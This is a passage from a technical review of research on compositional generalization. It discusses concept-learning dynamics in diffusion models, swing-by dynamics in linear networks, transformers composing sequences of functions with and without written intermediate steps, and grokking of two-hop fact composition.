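Park and colleagues propose that a model learns a concept in a phase transition, suddenly and at nearly the same step regardless of the random initialization, but that the delay before ordinary labels can elicit the concept can be arbitrarily long. They contrast this sudden learning with grokking, where other researchers have found gradual internal progress before a late jump in test accuracy. The consistency across runs is good evidence about timing, but the evidence for suddenness is weaker because a red-or-blue classifier can exaggerate it, as the colour probe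 of Okawa and colleagues can.

The results for photographs are less clear-cut. Park and colleagues trained the same kind of network for two million steps on CelebA faces, with women wearing hats as the missing class. Given ordinary labels, the network kept generating women without hats. With the latent intervention, accuracy on women with hats began to rise at about 500,000 steps. In a second experiment, with smiling women as the missing class, the path first followed that of unsmiling women and then turned, but prompting with ordinary labels still did not fully work by the end of training. Park and colleagues suggest that the path began this way because gender probably has a stronger signal than smiling. This is a guess based on the behaviour it is meant to explain, because nobody can write down the process that generates photographs of faces.

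### Labels that leave something out

People rarely mention in captions that a strawberry is red, so a network may never learn to treat the colour as separate from the fruit. When Park and colleagues asked a public image generator for a yellow strawberry, it drew a red one. To study the problem in a controlled way, they trained networks on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, with 1,000 images of each, and deleted the word "red" from some of the labels for red triangles. They then asked the networks for blue triangles, using complete labels.

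Cutting more labels increased the amount of training the network needed to reach 80 percent accuracy. Triangles that were supposed to be blue also shifted from blue through purple to red. When no label for a triangle mentioned colour, the network drew only red triangles. As with Okawa and colleagues' small triangles, the training data then fit two rules equally well, because knowing that a shape was a triangle was enough to predict that it was red.

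A second equation describes this drift. If *α* is the percentage of labels without the colour word, the surface becomes

*L* = ((1 − *sα*) − *z*_colour)² + (1 − *z*_shape)²

with *s* = 0.01. With complete labels the lowest point lies at a blue triangle, with half the labels cut it lies midway between blue and red, and with all of them cut it lies at a red triangle. This fits the average path better than it fits single runs. With half the labels cut, the equation places every network at purple, yet in the experiment the ordinary label failed after 2,000 steps in three of five runs and worked in the other two. Overprompting reached full accuracy after about 1,000 steps, so missing labels had delayed the response to ordinary requests more than they had damaged the underlying ability.

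Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, found a similar effect when they removed less information from the labels. They trained a diffusion transformer on shapes like those Okawa and colleagues used, and dropped each concept from the label at random 10 percent of the time. The model then failed to generate several unseen combinations, even though the labels at test time were complete. Replacing exact values with one of two categories, such as "red" instead of a precise hue, also made generalization less stable, and combining the two changes harmed it most.

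Park and colleagues thus gave their networks unusually helpful labels in the main experiment. The labels' numerical format also made overprompting possible, because researchers can't ask for something bluer when the only labels are "red" and "blue".

The type of network also matters. Farid and colleagues compared diffusion models, whose outputs are continuous numbers, with MaskGIT, an image generator that predicts discrete tokens. The diffusion models handled combinations two changes away from the training data, but MaskGIT struggled with them. Replacing MaskGIT's token prediction with a continuous output brought most of the improvement. Even among diffusion transformers, progress was gradual with a continuous image encoding and more abrupt with a discrete one. Park and colleagues state their hypothesis for generative models in general, but they tested it on a type that composes comparatively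 well. The suddenness may also depend partly on how the network encodes its images.

### Revealing an ability or supplying part of it

Park and colleagues describe the small-blue-circle network as competent before it performs well. The distinction between competence and performance comes from linguistics and psychology. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) defines competence as the internal knowledge that underlies a capacity, and performance as the observable behaviour of a system exercising that capacity. A student can pass a test by cheating or fail it by panicking, whatever their competence. The paper argues that researchers who study language models worry a great deal about mistaking good performance for competence, but rarely about mistaking poor performance for a lack of it.

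Hidden capabilities are a case of the second kind, and Park and colleagues have good reasons to think the network has one. Overprompting and the latent intervention leave the network's weights unchanged, and they start to work at about the same training step even though they act at different points. Both fail at earlier checkpoints, so neither can produce a small blue circle from a network that has learned nothing about colour.

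Each time, however, the researchers helped by using the right answer, which they knew, to keep the best of five labels or by searching through sixteen settings of *α* and *β*. More importantly, the latent intervention adds blueness and removes largeness, so the researchers had already broken the request into its parts. The network could respond to both changes at once in a combination it had never seen, which is part of composition. But composition also requires working out from the label which changes to make, and the network couldn't yet do this reliably at 6,000 steps. By the usual test of compositional generalization, it did not yet have the ability.

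Swapping in the embedding module more clearly adds something to the model, because the module carries thousands of steps of later training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a language model. Copying attention patterns from a trained model into an earlier checkpoint made a capability appear before it would have arisen naturally. The paper concludes that learning these patterns was the bottleneck. This concerns what the earlier model lacked and doesn't show that it already had the whole ability.

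Changing a network's internal state can also push it outside the range it takes in normal use, which is a general problem with this method. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common interventions do this. For example, suppose all natural states for some class lie within a circle of radius *r*. Combining the first coordinate of a state at the circle's right edge with the second coordinate of a state at its top edge gives a state √2 × *r* from the centre, which is outside the circle, although each coordinate was natural by itself. In constructed examples, the paper showed that such states can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use and still give the output the researcher hoped for.

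They did not test the intervention of Park and colleagues, which uses a label for blue well outside the training range and multiplies the blue component by up to four. If that intervention puts the network in an unnatural state, this is an objection to the stronger claim that the network, in its normal operation, already represents colour and size separately, but not to the claim that some input to the image network yields a small blue circle. The success of overprompting only partly reduces this worry, because an exaggerated label is also outside the training range.

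### A solvable model of the detour

In *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) aim to derive the order of learning and the detour from the training process. They leave out the images and train a network to copy its input, a task they call structured identity mapping. They base the task on the fact that a perfect generator followed by a perfect classifier also returns its input. If the generator is given the label (1, 0, 1), the classifier should output (1, 0, 1) for the resulting image.

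The training inputs form *s* clusters, one for each concept. The centre of cluster *k* lies on axis *k*, and its distance from the origin, *μₖ*, represents the strength of the concept signal. The cluster's spread along that axis, *σₖ*, represents the variety of the data. The test input is the sum of all the centres. With two concepts, the network trains on inputs near (*μ*₁, 0) and (0, *μ*₂), which could represent small red and large blue circles, and is tested on (*μ*₁, *μ*₂), which would represent a small blue circle.

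Yang and colleagues first solve the task exactly for a network with one linear layer, which multiplies its input by a table of weights. If the weights start close to zero, the output for concept *k* after training time *t* is approximately

*μₖ*(1 − exp(−*aₖt*)), where *aₖ* = *σₖ*² + *μₖ*²/*s*

A concept with a stronger signal or more varied data has a larger *aₖ*, so the network learns it sooner. If *μ*₁ = 2, *μ*₂ = 1 and the spread is 0.05 on both axes, then *a*₁ is about 2.0 and *a*₂ about 0.5, so the weaker concept takes about four times as long to reach any given fraction of its target. In the formula, the remaining error shrinks exponentially, so learning also slows near the end.

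Variety can make up for a weak signal, but in this example the spread on the second axis would have to reach about 1.23 for the model to learn the two concepts equally fast. The cluster centred at (2, 0) would then extend well past the test point at (2, 1), so the test would no longer be out-of-distribution. Yang and colleagues warn of the same problem when the spread is as large as the signal.

The one-layer network learns each concept independently, so its output moves steadily towards the test point. In experiments with deeper networks, however, the output first moved towards the test point, then swung towards the training cluster with the strongest signal, and only later turned back towards the test point. This pattern is called swing-by dynamics.

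To explain it, they analyse a network with two linear layers that share their weights, *f*(*x*) = *UU*ᵀ*x*. The product *W* = *UU*ᵀ is again a table of weights. In the example with two concepts, *w*₁₁ passes size on to size, *w*₂₂ passes colour on to colour, and *w*₁₂ passes each concept on to the other. Perfect copying requires *w*₁₁ = *w*₂₂ = 1 and *w*₁₂ = 0. At the test input (2, 1), the output for colour is 2*w*₁₂ + *w*₂₂.

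Leaving out a term that their proofs show to be small, the weight between two different concepts changes at the rate

d*wᵢⱼ*/d*t* = *wᵢⱼ*(*aᵢ* + *aⱼ*) − ½*wᵢⱼ*[*wᵢᵢ*(3*aᵢ* + *aⱼ*) + *wⱼⱼ*(3*aⱼ* + *aᵢ*)]

and a weight from a concept to itself changes at the rate 2*aᵢwᵢᵢ*(1 − *wᵢᵢ*). While all the weights are tiny, each one grows exponentially. In the example, the growth rates are about 4.0 for *w*₁₁, 2.5 for the leak *w*₁₂ and 1.0 for *w*₂₂. The leak therefore grows faster than the weight that the network actually needs for colour.

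If the leak starts out positive, a request for a small circle also makes the output bluer. This lowers the test error on the missing combination, a small blue circle, but it is a mistake for the small red circles in the training data. Training begins to correct the mistake once *w*₁₁ passes about 0.77, when the second term in the equation outweighs the first and the leak starts to shrink. The colour output can then fall back, which reverses the early progress and bends the path towards small red circles. Meanwhile *w*₂₂ keeps growing slowly, and when it is large enough, the output turns towards blue again, this time through the correct weight.

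The loss on the training clusters falls throughout, so that curve alone shows nothing unusual. This distinguishes the effect from double descent as usually explained, in which noise or an oversized network makes test error fall, rise and fall again on data of the same kind as the training set.

The reversal does not always happen. A leak that starts negative gives no false progress, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments with 64 input dimensions instead of two, the test error only fell more slowly for a while. They also produced curves with three and four descents, but had to select the signal strengths and random seeds. Their proofs assume tiny starting weights, small training steps and clearly different signals. If a leak starts too large or two signals are too similar, the leak can drive a needed weight to zero before that weight has grown. The network then stays stuck with a combination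 of some concepts and never learns the rest.

### The check in diffusion models

Yang and colleagues returned to images to test the predictions. They trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, with diameters of 70 and 30 percent of the image, and varied the difference between the colours from 0.2 to 0.7. Changing this colour signal reversed the order in which the model learned colour and size, as Park and colleagues had already found. In concept space, the path for small blue circles bent towards the concept with the stronger signal before reaching the correct corner. The error in that space fell, rose and fell again, matching the new prediction, and learning slowed roughly exponentially.

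The rise in error is the most informative of these results because the theory predicted it before the experiment. It supports the pattern the theory predicts but not yet the mechanism it proposes, because a diffusion network has no single weight corresponding to *w*₁₂, and Yang and colleagues did not measure an equivalent of the leak inside the network. The experiment is also not an independent replication, since the two papers share several researchers and use nearly the same images.

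Their equations also suggest a simpler reading of the hidden capability, in which overprompting works earlier because a stronger label needs a smaller weight. In the two-layer model, the weight for colour follows a smooth S-shaped curve. If a classifier calls a circle blue once the output is halfway from red to blue, the ordinary label succeeds when the weight reaches 0.5. The strongest label used in overprompting is 2.75 times as far from red as the ordinary one in the red and blue channels, so it succeeds when the weight reaches about 0.18. A weight that starts at 0.001 gets there in 78 percent of the time it needs to reach 0.5. In the experiment, overprompting worked at about 6,000 steps and the ordinary label at about 8,000, a ratio of 75 percent.

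The close match is partly luck, because a starting weight of 0.01 would give 67 percent. But a single response that grows smoothly could still produce the gap between the two kinds of request, without a separate stage in which the ability is complete but hidden. It would not explain the runs in which the ordinary label never worked. In the model, the weight either grows to 1, so that the ordinary label works, or is driven to zero by a leak, which leaves a stronger label nothing to amplify. Yet overprompting succeeded in every run. Measuring how the hue of the circles responds to stronger labels before step 6,000 would help decide between the two readings. A faint response that grows steadily would favour the smooth curve, while no response until the turn would favour the phase transition that Park and colleagues propose.

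## Transformers that generalize from a few dozen function sequences

The image experiments had only a few missing combinations to test. Ramesh and colleagues studied how far a network can generalize from a small set of examples when there are thousands or millions of combinations. They trained transformers to apply sequences of functions to short strings of symbols. A network trained on about 1 percent of the permitted sequences got most of the others right, but only if the training data chained some functions together. It failed when a function moved from its usual place in the sequence.

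### The task

Each input begins with five task tokens, which specify the functions to apply and their order. The functions act on the six data tokens that follow, which are drawn at random from a vocabulary of ten symbols. Each function is either a bijection or a permutation. A bijection is a look-up table that gives each symbol its own fixed replacement, different from every other symbol's, so there are 10! = 3,628,800 bijections. A permutation rearranges the six data tokens without changing the symbols, so there are 6! = 720 permutations. The step-by-step experiments use bijections.

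One bijection in the paper, here called *g*, turns the symbols 1 to 10 into 10, 4, 6, 9, 3, 2, 5, 7, 1 and 8 respectively. Let *h* be a second table, invented for this example, that adds 1 to each symbol and turns 10 into 1. Every sequence has five positions, so the identity function, which copies the string unchanged, fills any position that isn't needed. The sequence *g*, identity, identity, *h*, identity then works like this:

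| Step | Function | String after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 8 3 9 3 2 7 |
| 1 | *g* | 7 6 1 6 4 5 |
| 2 | identity | 7 6 1 6 4 5 |
| 3 | identity | 7 6 1 6 4 5 |
| 4 | *h* | 8 7 2 7 5 6 |
| 5 | identity | 8 7 2 7 5 6 |

Applying *h* before *g* would give 1 9 8 9 6 7, so the network has to apply the functions in the right order. In the step-by-step format, it outputs all five strings, 30 symbols in total, and can use each one when producing the next. In the direct format, it outputs only the last string, and with five bijections it failed to generalize even from 2,000 training sequences.

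The main set-up has 21 functions, made up of four for each of the five positions and the identity, which can appear anywhere. In an in-order composition, each position uses either one of its own four functions or the identity, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences. If any function can appear at any position, there are 21⁵ = 4,084,101. Ramesh and colleagues give this as the number of out-of-order compositions, although it includes the 3,125 in-order ones.

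It also includes many sequences that give the same result, because moving an identity changes the sequence but not the final string. Ignoring the identities leaves at most 3,368,421 different sequences. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) examines this kind of equivalence by varying how much of it there is between the training and test sets.

The standard network had 12 layers and trained on 100,000 examples for 100 passes, or about 20,000 steps. To score the network on a function sequence, the researchers tested it on 1,000 random strings and measured the share of symbols in the final string that were correct. Guessing gives about 10 percent. They also tried an all-or-nothing score, which showed broadly the same trends.

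### How few sequences are enough

The researchers varied which function sequences the network saw in training, keeping the number of examples at 100,000. Single-function sequences contain at most one function other than the identity. There are 21 of them, including the one made up entirely of identities.

| Function sequences in training | Accuracy over all 3,125 in-order sequences |
|---|---|
| 21 single-function | 14% |
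| 21 single-function and 5 random | 76% |
| 21 single-function and 10 random | 93% |
| 25 random | 75% |
| 50 random | 98% |
| 100 random | 100% |

The network trained only on single functions applied every function perfectly on its own. On in-order sequences of two functions it scored 47 percent, on three it scored 14 percent, and on four or five it did no better than guessing. Adding ten longer sequences to its training data raised the overall score from 14 to 93 percent. Those sequences contained no new functions, so the network must have learned something about chaining from them.

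One likely explanation is that the network did not learn where to read the input for each step. In a single-function sequence, the string stays the same until the one real function acts on it, so the network can apply that function to the original string at the start of the prompt and never make a mistake in training. With two functions, this gives the wrong answer, because the second function has to act on the result of the first. Ramesh and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for the failure even if the network had learned the individual functions well.

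A network trained only on sequences of two functions also did not generalize to most of the 3,125 sequences, whereas training on sequences of three or more could make it generalize. It did score well under what the paper calls guided generation, apparently a test in which the network continues from correct intermediate strings instead of its own. If so, it could carry out many of the individual steps but could not complete a long chain without errors.

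A few dozen sequences can be enough because the network can handle all 3,125 sequences by learning 20 tables of ten entries each, one for each function other than the identity, and a reliable way to choose the next function. Ramesh and colleagues estimate the number of training sequences needed with the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many random draws it takes to obtain every item in a set. Each training sequence contains *L* functions. If the network learns a function as soon as it appears, the number of sequences needed to learn *F* functions grows roughly as (*F* log *F*)/*L*.

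In the in-order task, a set of 17 random sequences has a 56 percent chance of including all five choices at every position, and a set of 25 has a 91 percent chance. Measured accuracy after training on 25 random sequences was lower in the main experiment, at 75 percent, but reached 93 percent in a separate series of runs. In the main experiment, accuracy averaged 48 percent on test sequences containing one particular function, compared with 66 to 88 percent for each of the other nineteen. The network had evidently learned that function poorly, and it appears in a fifth of all in-order sequences.

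In the separate series, scores also sometimes fell as sequences were added, for example from 96.5 percent with 30 sequences to 92.1 percent with 35. The exact percentages for small training sets therefore depend a good deal on which sequences the program draws, or on chance in training. The broad result is more secure, since networks trained on 50 or more random sequences nearly always scored above 98 percent.

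### Why the recurrent networks failed

Ramesh and colleagues gave the same task to long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a kind of recurrent network. After training on 50 in-order sequences, several LSTMs answered those sequences almost perfectly, but none scored above 29 percent on the rest. A transformer with a single layer could generalize from the same number of sequences. Changing its number of attention heads made no difference, but stacking up to 60 layers reduced accuracy. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of training very deep networks.

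An LSTM has to remember the names of all five functions while it writes the intermediate strings. To make this easier, the researchers changed the prompt so that each function's name came immediately before the string it should produce. They trained on 100 sequences this time, and the best LSTM reached 88.5 percent. They emphasize that this is still short of perfect and conclude that long-range memory can't be the only problem. But the improvement is large, even allowing for the bigger training set. It suggests that much of the LSTMs' difficulty was in finding the right function name at the right moment, which a transformer can do by looking back with attention.

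### Functions out of their usual place

In the in-order data, a function's name always predicts its position. Ramesh and colleagues built in this correlation to imitate real data, where an ability appears in only some of the settings where it could be useful. Their example is multiplication, which appears in web text mostly with numbers of one to three digits.

They measure departure from the usual order by displacement, the number of positions holding a function that belongs to another position. For example, if the functions in a sequence come from the sets for positions 1, 4, 3, 2 and 5, the displacement is 2. The table gives accuracy for sequences of five functions, none of which is the identity.

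| Function sequences in training | No displacement | 1 displaced | 3 displaced | 5 displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 single-function | 11% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 21 single-function and 10 in-order | 88% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 in-order | 100% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 out-of-order | 32% | 32% | 31% | 30% |
| 21 single-function and 100 out-of-order | 69% | 65% | 55% | 42% |
| 21 single-function, 10 in-order and 100 out-of-order | 74% | 68% | 59% | 48% |

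The network trained on 100 in-order sequences scored perfectly on all the in-order tests, but moving a single function out of position reduced its accuracy to chance. Chain length did not explain the failure, because the network scored 13 percent even when the test consisted of one displaced function and four identity functions. It had learned to apply the function in one position but could not apply it in the others.

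Adding out-of-order sequences to the training data helped, but none of these training sets produced full generalization. One reason is that 100 out-of-order sequences contain few examples of each function in each position. If the program draws functions evenly, a given function appears in a given position in about five of them. In 100 in-order sequences, it appears in its one permitted position about 20 times.

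Small errors also accumulate along the chain. The network trained on single functions and 100 out-of-order sequences scored 81 percent on one displaced function alone. If five displaced steps each succeeded independently at that rate, all five would succeed 35 percent of the time, and lucky guesses would add a few points. The measured score on five displaced functions was 42 percent. Displacement isn't the only source of error, because the same network fell from 100 percent on one function to 69 percent on five when every function was in its usual place.

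In another experiment, the researchers used the same four functions at all five positions, so each function appeared in every position during training. This again gives 3,125 sequences, of which 1,365 are different if identities are ignored. Training on 50 random sequences was now enough for 100 percent accuracy in any order, so transformers can handle changes in order. With only four functions, each one appears about ten times in each position across 50 sequences. With 20 functions, the same coverage would take many more sequences. Ramesh and colleagues likewise conclude that out-of-order generalization may need much more data.

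### Selecting a function and computing it

To explain how a transformer could solve the task, Ramesh and colleagues designed one by hand and proved that it works. It has one layer and handles a simplified task with three functions and one data symbol. The network runs once for each step. Attention uses the position in the sequence to find the name of that step's function and adds it to the representation of the current symbol. The feed-forward layer then looks up the answer.

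The look-up needs one hidden unit for each pair of a function and a symbol. A unit's input increases by 1 if the current symbol is its own, and decreases by 1 if the current function is not its own. The total is therefore 1 if both match, and 0 or −1 otherwise. The unit passes on only positive totals, so exactly one unit is active. When the symbol is 8 and the function is *g* from the example above, the outgoing weights of the active unit replace the 8 with a 7. With 21 functions and ten symbols, this takes 210 hidden units. The trained one-layer networks needed about 500, and the researchers conjecture that the extra ones make training easier.

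They then looked for the same division of labour in trained networks. For their probe, they took the network's own output layer, which normally reads only the final state, and applied it to the states after each attention layer and each feed-forward layer. In a 12-layer network trained on 100 in-order sequences, the share of correct symbols rose sharply after feed-forward layers near the end and rarely after attention layers. In a one-layer network, it did not rise at all after attention and then rose sharply after the feed-forward layer. (One caption attributes the rise to attention layers, but the text and the main figure agree on the feed-forward layers.)

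The researchers also mapped which earlier tokens the one-layer network attended to, averaging over 1,000 input strings. At each step, attention concentrated on the name of the function to apply and on the symbol to apply it to. The network has to find this symbol because each string has six, and the one it needs is in the previous string.

These observations fit the hand-built design well, but they don't prove that the trained network works the same way. The probe detects a result only in the form that the output layer reads, so an attention layer could already have computed part of the answer in another form. An attention map shows where a layer takes information from, but little about how later layers use it. Both methods also observe the network without changing it. A stronger test would replace the information that attention fetches about one function with the information about another,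 then check whether the feed-forward layer computes the other function.

The attention maps are clearest for the one-layer network and hard to interpret for the 12-layer network. The researchers only suspect that deeper networks spread the functions across several layers. The published abstract uses suitably cautious wording, saying that attention layers "seem to select" the function.

The hand-built network looks up an answer from the function and the symbol alone, so it would work with the functions in any order. The 12-layer network trained on in-order sequences failed when functions were displaced, so it must have learned something more tied to position. In networks trained only on in-order sequences, the names of functions from the same position had related representations, so a name's representation may encode where its function usually stands as well as which function it is. When the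 function moves, this could disrupt attention, the look-up or both, but the experiments don't show which.

### When longer sequences come first

Okawa and colleagues found that their diffusion model produced nearby combinations before distant ones. In an early version of their paper, Ramesh and colleagues summarized that result as learning individual functions before their compositions. To see whether transformers also learn in this order, they tracked accuracy during training separately for sequences with zero to five real functions.

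The order in which the network learned compositions depended on the training data. With the 21 single-function sequences and a few longer ones, the network learned short compositions first and long ones later. With 25 random in-order sequences, it did better on long compositions than on short ones. With 50 random sequences, this pattern disappeared.

The make-up of the random sequences explains much of this. Of the 3,125 in-order sequences, 2,304 contain four or five real functions, and only 21 contain one or none. A random set of 25 will therefore have about 18 long sequences and usually no single-function ones. For a network trained on that set, a single function among four identities is unusual, while a new chain of five functions is much like the training examples. When the training data consist mostly of single functions, the long chain is the unusual case. In both experiments, the network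 improves sooner on the kind of sequence it has seen more of. This is compatible with the order that Okawa and colleagues observed, if one measures distance from the training data instead of just counting the parts.

This result does rule out the claim that a network always passes tests of the parts before it passes tests of the whole. The weaker claim that the network must be able to carry out each operation within the chain still holds, because it has to apply five functions to write five correct intermediate strings. But it can't yet reliably apply one of those functions in an unfamiliar setting, with copying before and after. So acquiring an atomic ability doesn't mean the network can use it anywhere, which the displacement results show even more clearly.

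The finding also complicates the multiplicative account. Every sequence in this task has five steps, because copying is a step too. If the network's accuracy on a sequence were the product of its accuracies on five independent steps, it could do worse on sequences with many identities only if it were less accurate at copying than at applying other functions. In random sequences, each position holds the identity as often as any of its other four functions, so copying was not rarer than the alternatives. Either copying is harder to learn for some other reason, or success at one step depends on the functions around it. Scoring each intermediate string as well as the final one would help distinguish these possibilities.

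Ramesh and colleagues conclude that tests of single abilities can underestimate a model that has learned to combine them, and that the number of combinations may be too large to test one by one. Their results show that such tests can also overestimate a model, since the network trained only on single functions would pass every test of those functions but fail almost every test of a longer chain.

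## Writing out intermediate results versus answering directly

A transformer produces each output symbol in one forward pass, a single run of the input through its layers. In the step-by-step format, each string the network writes becomes input for later passes, so no pass has to apply more than one function. In the direct format, a single pass has to apply all the functions to a symbol. Ramesh and colleagues trained networks in both formats, and most of the generalization disappeared in the direct format.

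### Function sequences without written steps

| Functions to compose | Possible compositions | Compositions in training | Result on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five bijections | 3,125 | 2,000 | Failure |
| Two bijections | 625 | 500 | Failure |
| One bijection and one permutation | 625 | 250 | Success |

Shortening the chain from five bijections to two did not help. But with a bijection and a permutation, networks with at least two or three layers generalized from 250 compositions to all 625. The best LSTM on the same task reached 69.1 percent.

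Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the mixed pair is easier because one function changes the symbols and the other changes their positions. Replacing the symbols and then rearranging them therefore gives the same string as rearranging them first, which is a simple case of composition equivalence, where different function sequences compute the same overall function. A network could also do both at once, with attention copying a symbol from the right position and the feed-forward layer replacing it. Two bijections generally give different results in different orders, so the network has to finish one before it starts the other.

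### Why order matters inside a single pass

Suppose a network has learned function *F* in layer 3 and function *G* in layer 7. It can compute *G* after *F* in a single pass, because the result of *F* moves up from layer 3 to layer 7. It can't compute *F* after *G* with the same two layers, because information doesn't flow back down within a pass. It needs another copy of *F* above layer 7 or of *G* below layer 3. If many functions can occur in any order, it needs copies of all of them at several depths. In the step-by-step format, the network writes the result of *G* into the text and the next pass starts again from the first layer, so one copy of each function is enough.

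Ramesh and colleagues also use their coupon-collector estimate to predict how much training data the direct format needs. They assume that a direct network learns a function only at the depth that matches the function's position in the sequence. For sequences of length *L*, it should then need about *L* times as many training sequences as a step-by-step network. About 50 sequences were enough step by step, so a direct network should need about 250 for five functions, but it failed with 2,000.

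A shortage of copies of each function across layers can't explain the direct format's failure on in-order data either. In that data, each function other than the identity has only one position, so the network needs it at only one depth. In a set of 2,000 random sequences, each function appears in its position about 400 times. The layer argument does give a good reason to expect trouble when functions can appear in any order.

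The architecture itself is capable of the task. Ramesh and colleagues proved that a three-layer transformer can apply any sequence of three bijections to a symbol in one pass. Their construction stacks three layers like the one they designed by hand for the step-by-step format, and each layer applies one function. They conjecture that a network of moderate width needs a number of layers proportional to the length of the sequence. A single very wide layer could also do it, but it would have to store every possible sequence as a separate function, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. The network that failed on five functions had 12 layers, which should have been more than enough.

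The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may settle on others that fit the training data equally well. Applying two bijections in a row is equivalent to applying a single third one, so a network can store each pair of functions in the training data as its own ten-entry table. For 500 pairs this takes 5,000 entries, compared with about 500 for the separate functions. The compact solution is harder to find because the training data omit the intermediate strings, so the network has to infer the individual functions from their combined effects. Ramesh and colleagues compare this to a computationally hard problem in algebra, finding the smallest set of elements that generates a group. Their explanation is still a hypothesis, and they trained for only 100 passes over the data. Work on stored facts suggests that much longer training can change the outcome.

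### Composing two stored facts

A language model that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in". Researchers call this two-hop reasoning, and Michelle is the bridge entity between the two facts. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer can learn to do this without writing down the bridge entity.

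The dataset had 2,000 invented entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 random relations to other entities, which makes 40,000 single facts. The training data included all of these, plus a random share of the two-hop facts that follow from 95 percent of the single facts. The other 5 percent, the isolated facts, appeared in training only on their own. The in-distribution test used new two-hop combinations of facts from the 95 percent, and the out-of-distribution test used combinations of two isolated facts.

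In the main run, the eight-layer network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when its best in-distribution accuracy was only 9.2 percent. With about 50 times as much training, this accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent, an example of grokking. The network made no progress on the isolated facts, even after 2 million steps.

The delay depended on the ratio of two-hop facts to single facts in the training data, which was 7.2 in the main run. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7 percent accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data, so the delay almost disappeared. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio did not change the relative delay. Wang and colleagues conclude that the make-up of the data matters more than the amount, contrary to earlier explanations of grokking.

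They then examined the network's internal states using causal tracing and the output-layer probe that Ramesh and colleagues used. For causal tracing, they ran the network on a slightly different input, copied one internal state from that run into the original run, and checked whether the answer changed. The function-sequence experiments included no such intervention.

By layer 5, the trained network had retrieved the first fact and represented the bridge entity. The upper layers then used the bridge entity and the second relation to retrieve the answer. The network already represented the bridge entity when grokking began, but changing that representation had little effect on the answer. This effect grew during grokking, so the network was mostly learning the second hop at that stage.

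Wang and colleagues explain the slow switch by counting what each solution has to store. At a ratio of 7.2, memorizing everything means storing about 274,000 two-hop facts and 40,000 single ones. The two-step solution needs at most two copies of the single facts, or 80,000 items. The researchers trained with weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero and favours solutions that need less storage. Stronger weight decay sped up grokking, as this account predicts. Ramesh and colleagues used only a hundredth as much weight decay, so it pushed their direct-format networks less strongly away from memorized answers, although nobody has tested whether this caused the failure.

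The same count explains why the isolated facts never combined. The upper layers need their own copy of any fact that serves as a second hop, and training produces this copy only for facts that appear as second hops in the training data. The network can retrieve an isolated fact directly from the lower layers, but the fact is missing from the upper layers, where the second hop happens. This is the layer argument of Ramesh and colleagues, now with evidence from inside a trained network.

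Two further experiments support this. When Wang and colleagues made the last four layers use the same weights as the first four, the network did learn to combine isolated facts, though much more slowly than the others. They also trained an ordinary transformer to compare two entities, for instance by age. This also requires two facts, but neither depends on the other, and the network retrieved both in parallel in its lower layers. It generalized to isolated facts without sharing weights. A transformer can therefore combine facts in a single pass even if it has never combined them before, provided it doesn't need one of them to look up the other.

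### Whether the learned circuit transfers

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network that shares weights across layers and has grokked two-hop composition will apply it to any fact it learns later. They used the same design of 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts, 5 percent of them isolated, with 18 two-hop facts for every single fact.

With normal training, the network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to recover the correct bridge entity for combinations of isolated facts. It did not reliably get from the bridge entity to the right answer until about a million steps.

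He and colleagues then gave another network extra examples that paired each isolated fact with an ordinary one, in both the first and the second hop, but still kept every combination of two isolated facts out of training. Within 300,000 steps, this network used the bridge entity in every correct answer on those combinations. They conclude that the path for composing facts forms early and that grokking slowly brings the remaining facts into it. This slow stage is unnecessary if the training data already show each fact in both hops.

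That shortcut is less general than it sounds, because the researchers chose the extra examples by looking up which isolated facts the test would use. A developer who doesn't know the future questions would have to cover far more facts. The extra examples also make the test easier, because a network that has seen a fact in both positions only has to combine it with a fact it hasn't been paired with before. In the original test, the network has to use a fact in a position where it has never seen it.

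A third network got the extra examples only for the second hop. Its accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but its answers didn't pass through a correct bridge entity. He and colleagues call this fake grokking. A late jump in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to compose in steps.

To test transfer, they fine-tuned the trained networks on 2,000 new facts, along with 8,000 old facts and the two-hop questions that the old facts could answer. If a new fact came first in a two-hop question, a network with the proper circuit immediately found the bridge entity and completed the second hop. If the new fact came second, the network usually found the bridge entity but not the answer. To find the answer, it needed another long phase of training or many examples of the new facts in combination. The fake-grokked network memorized the new facts but couldn't combine them with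 old ones.

Failure on the second hop is surprising here, since shared weights should make one stored copy of a fact available at every depth. The cause may be that the entity reaches the second hop in a different form. When the network learns the new fact about Michelle, her name is a token in the input. In the second hop, the network has only its own internal representation of her, produced by earlier layers, and a look-up that works from the token may not work from that representation. He and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary transformers to a mismatch of this kind, but they don't show that it explains the remaining failures with shared weights.

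*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same asymmetry. Its models generalized reliably when the second hop followed patterns from training, even if the first did not, but failed when the second hop was out-of-distribution. The models had learned the individual facts in both cases.

Changing the training data may help when changing the architecture is impractical. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) adds supervision on the identity function and finds that this small addition makes out-of-distribution two-hop composition possible. The paper proves the effect for a simplified network with uniform attention and finds that standard GPT-2 models behave similarly. But these models tend to reach the answer through a shortcut rather than by taking the two steps in sequence. Correct answers to new combinations therefore don't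 show how a network found them, as fake grokking also illustrates.

### What written steps add in graph navigation

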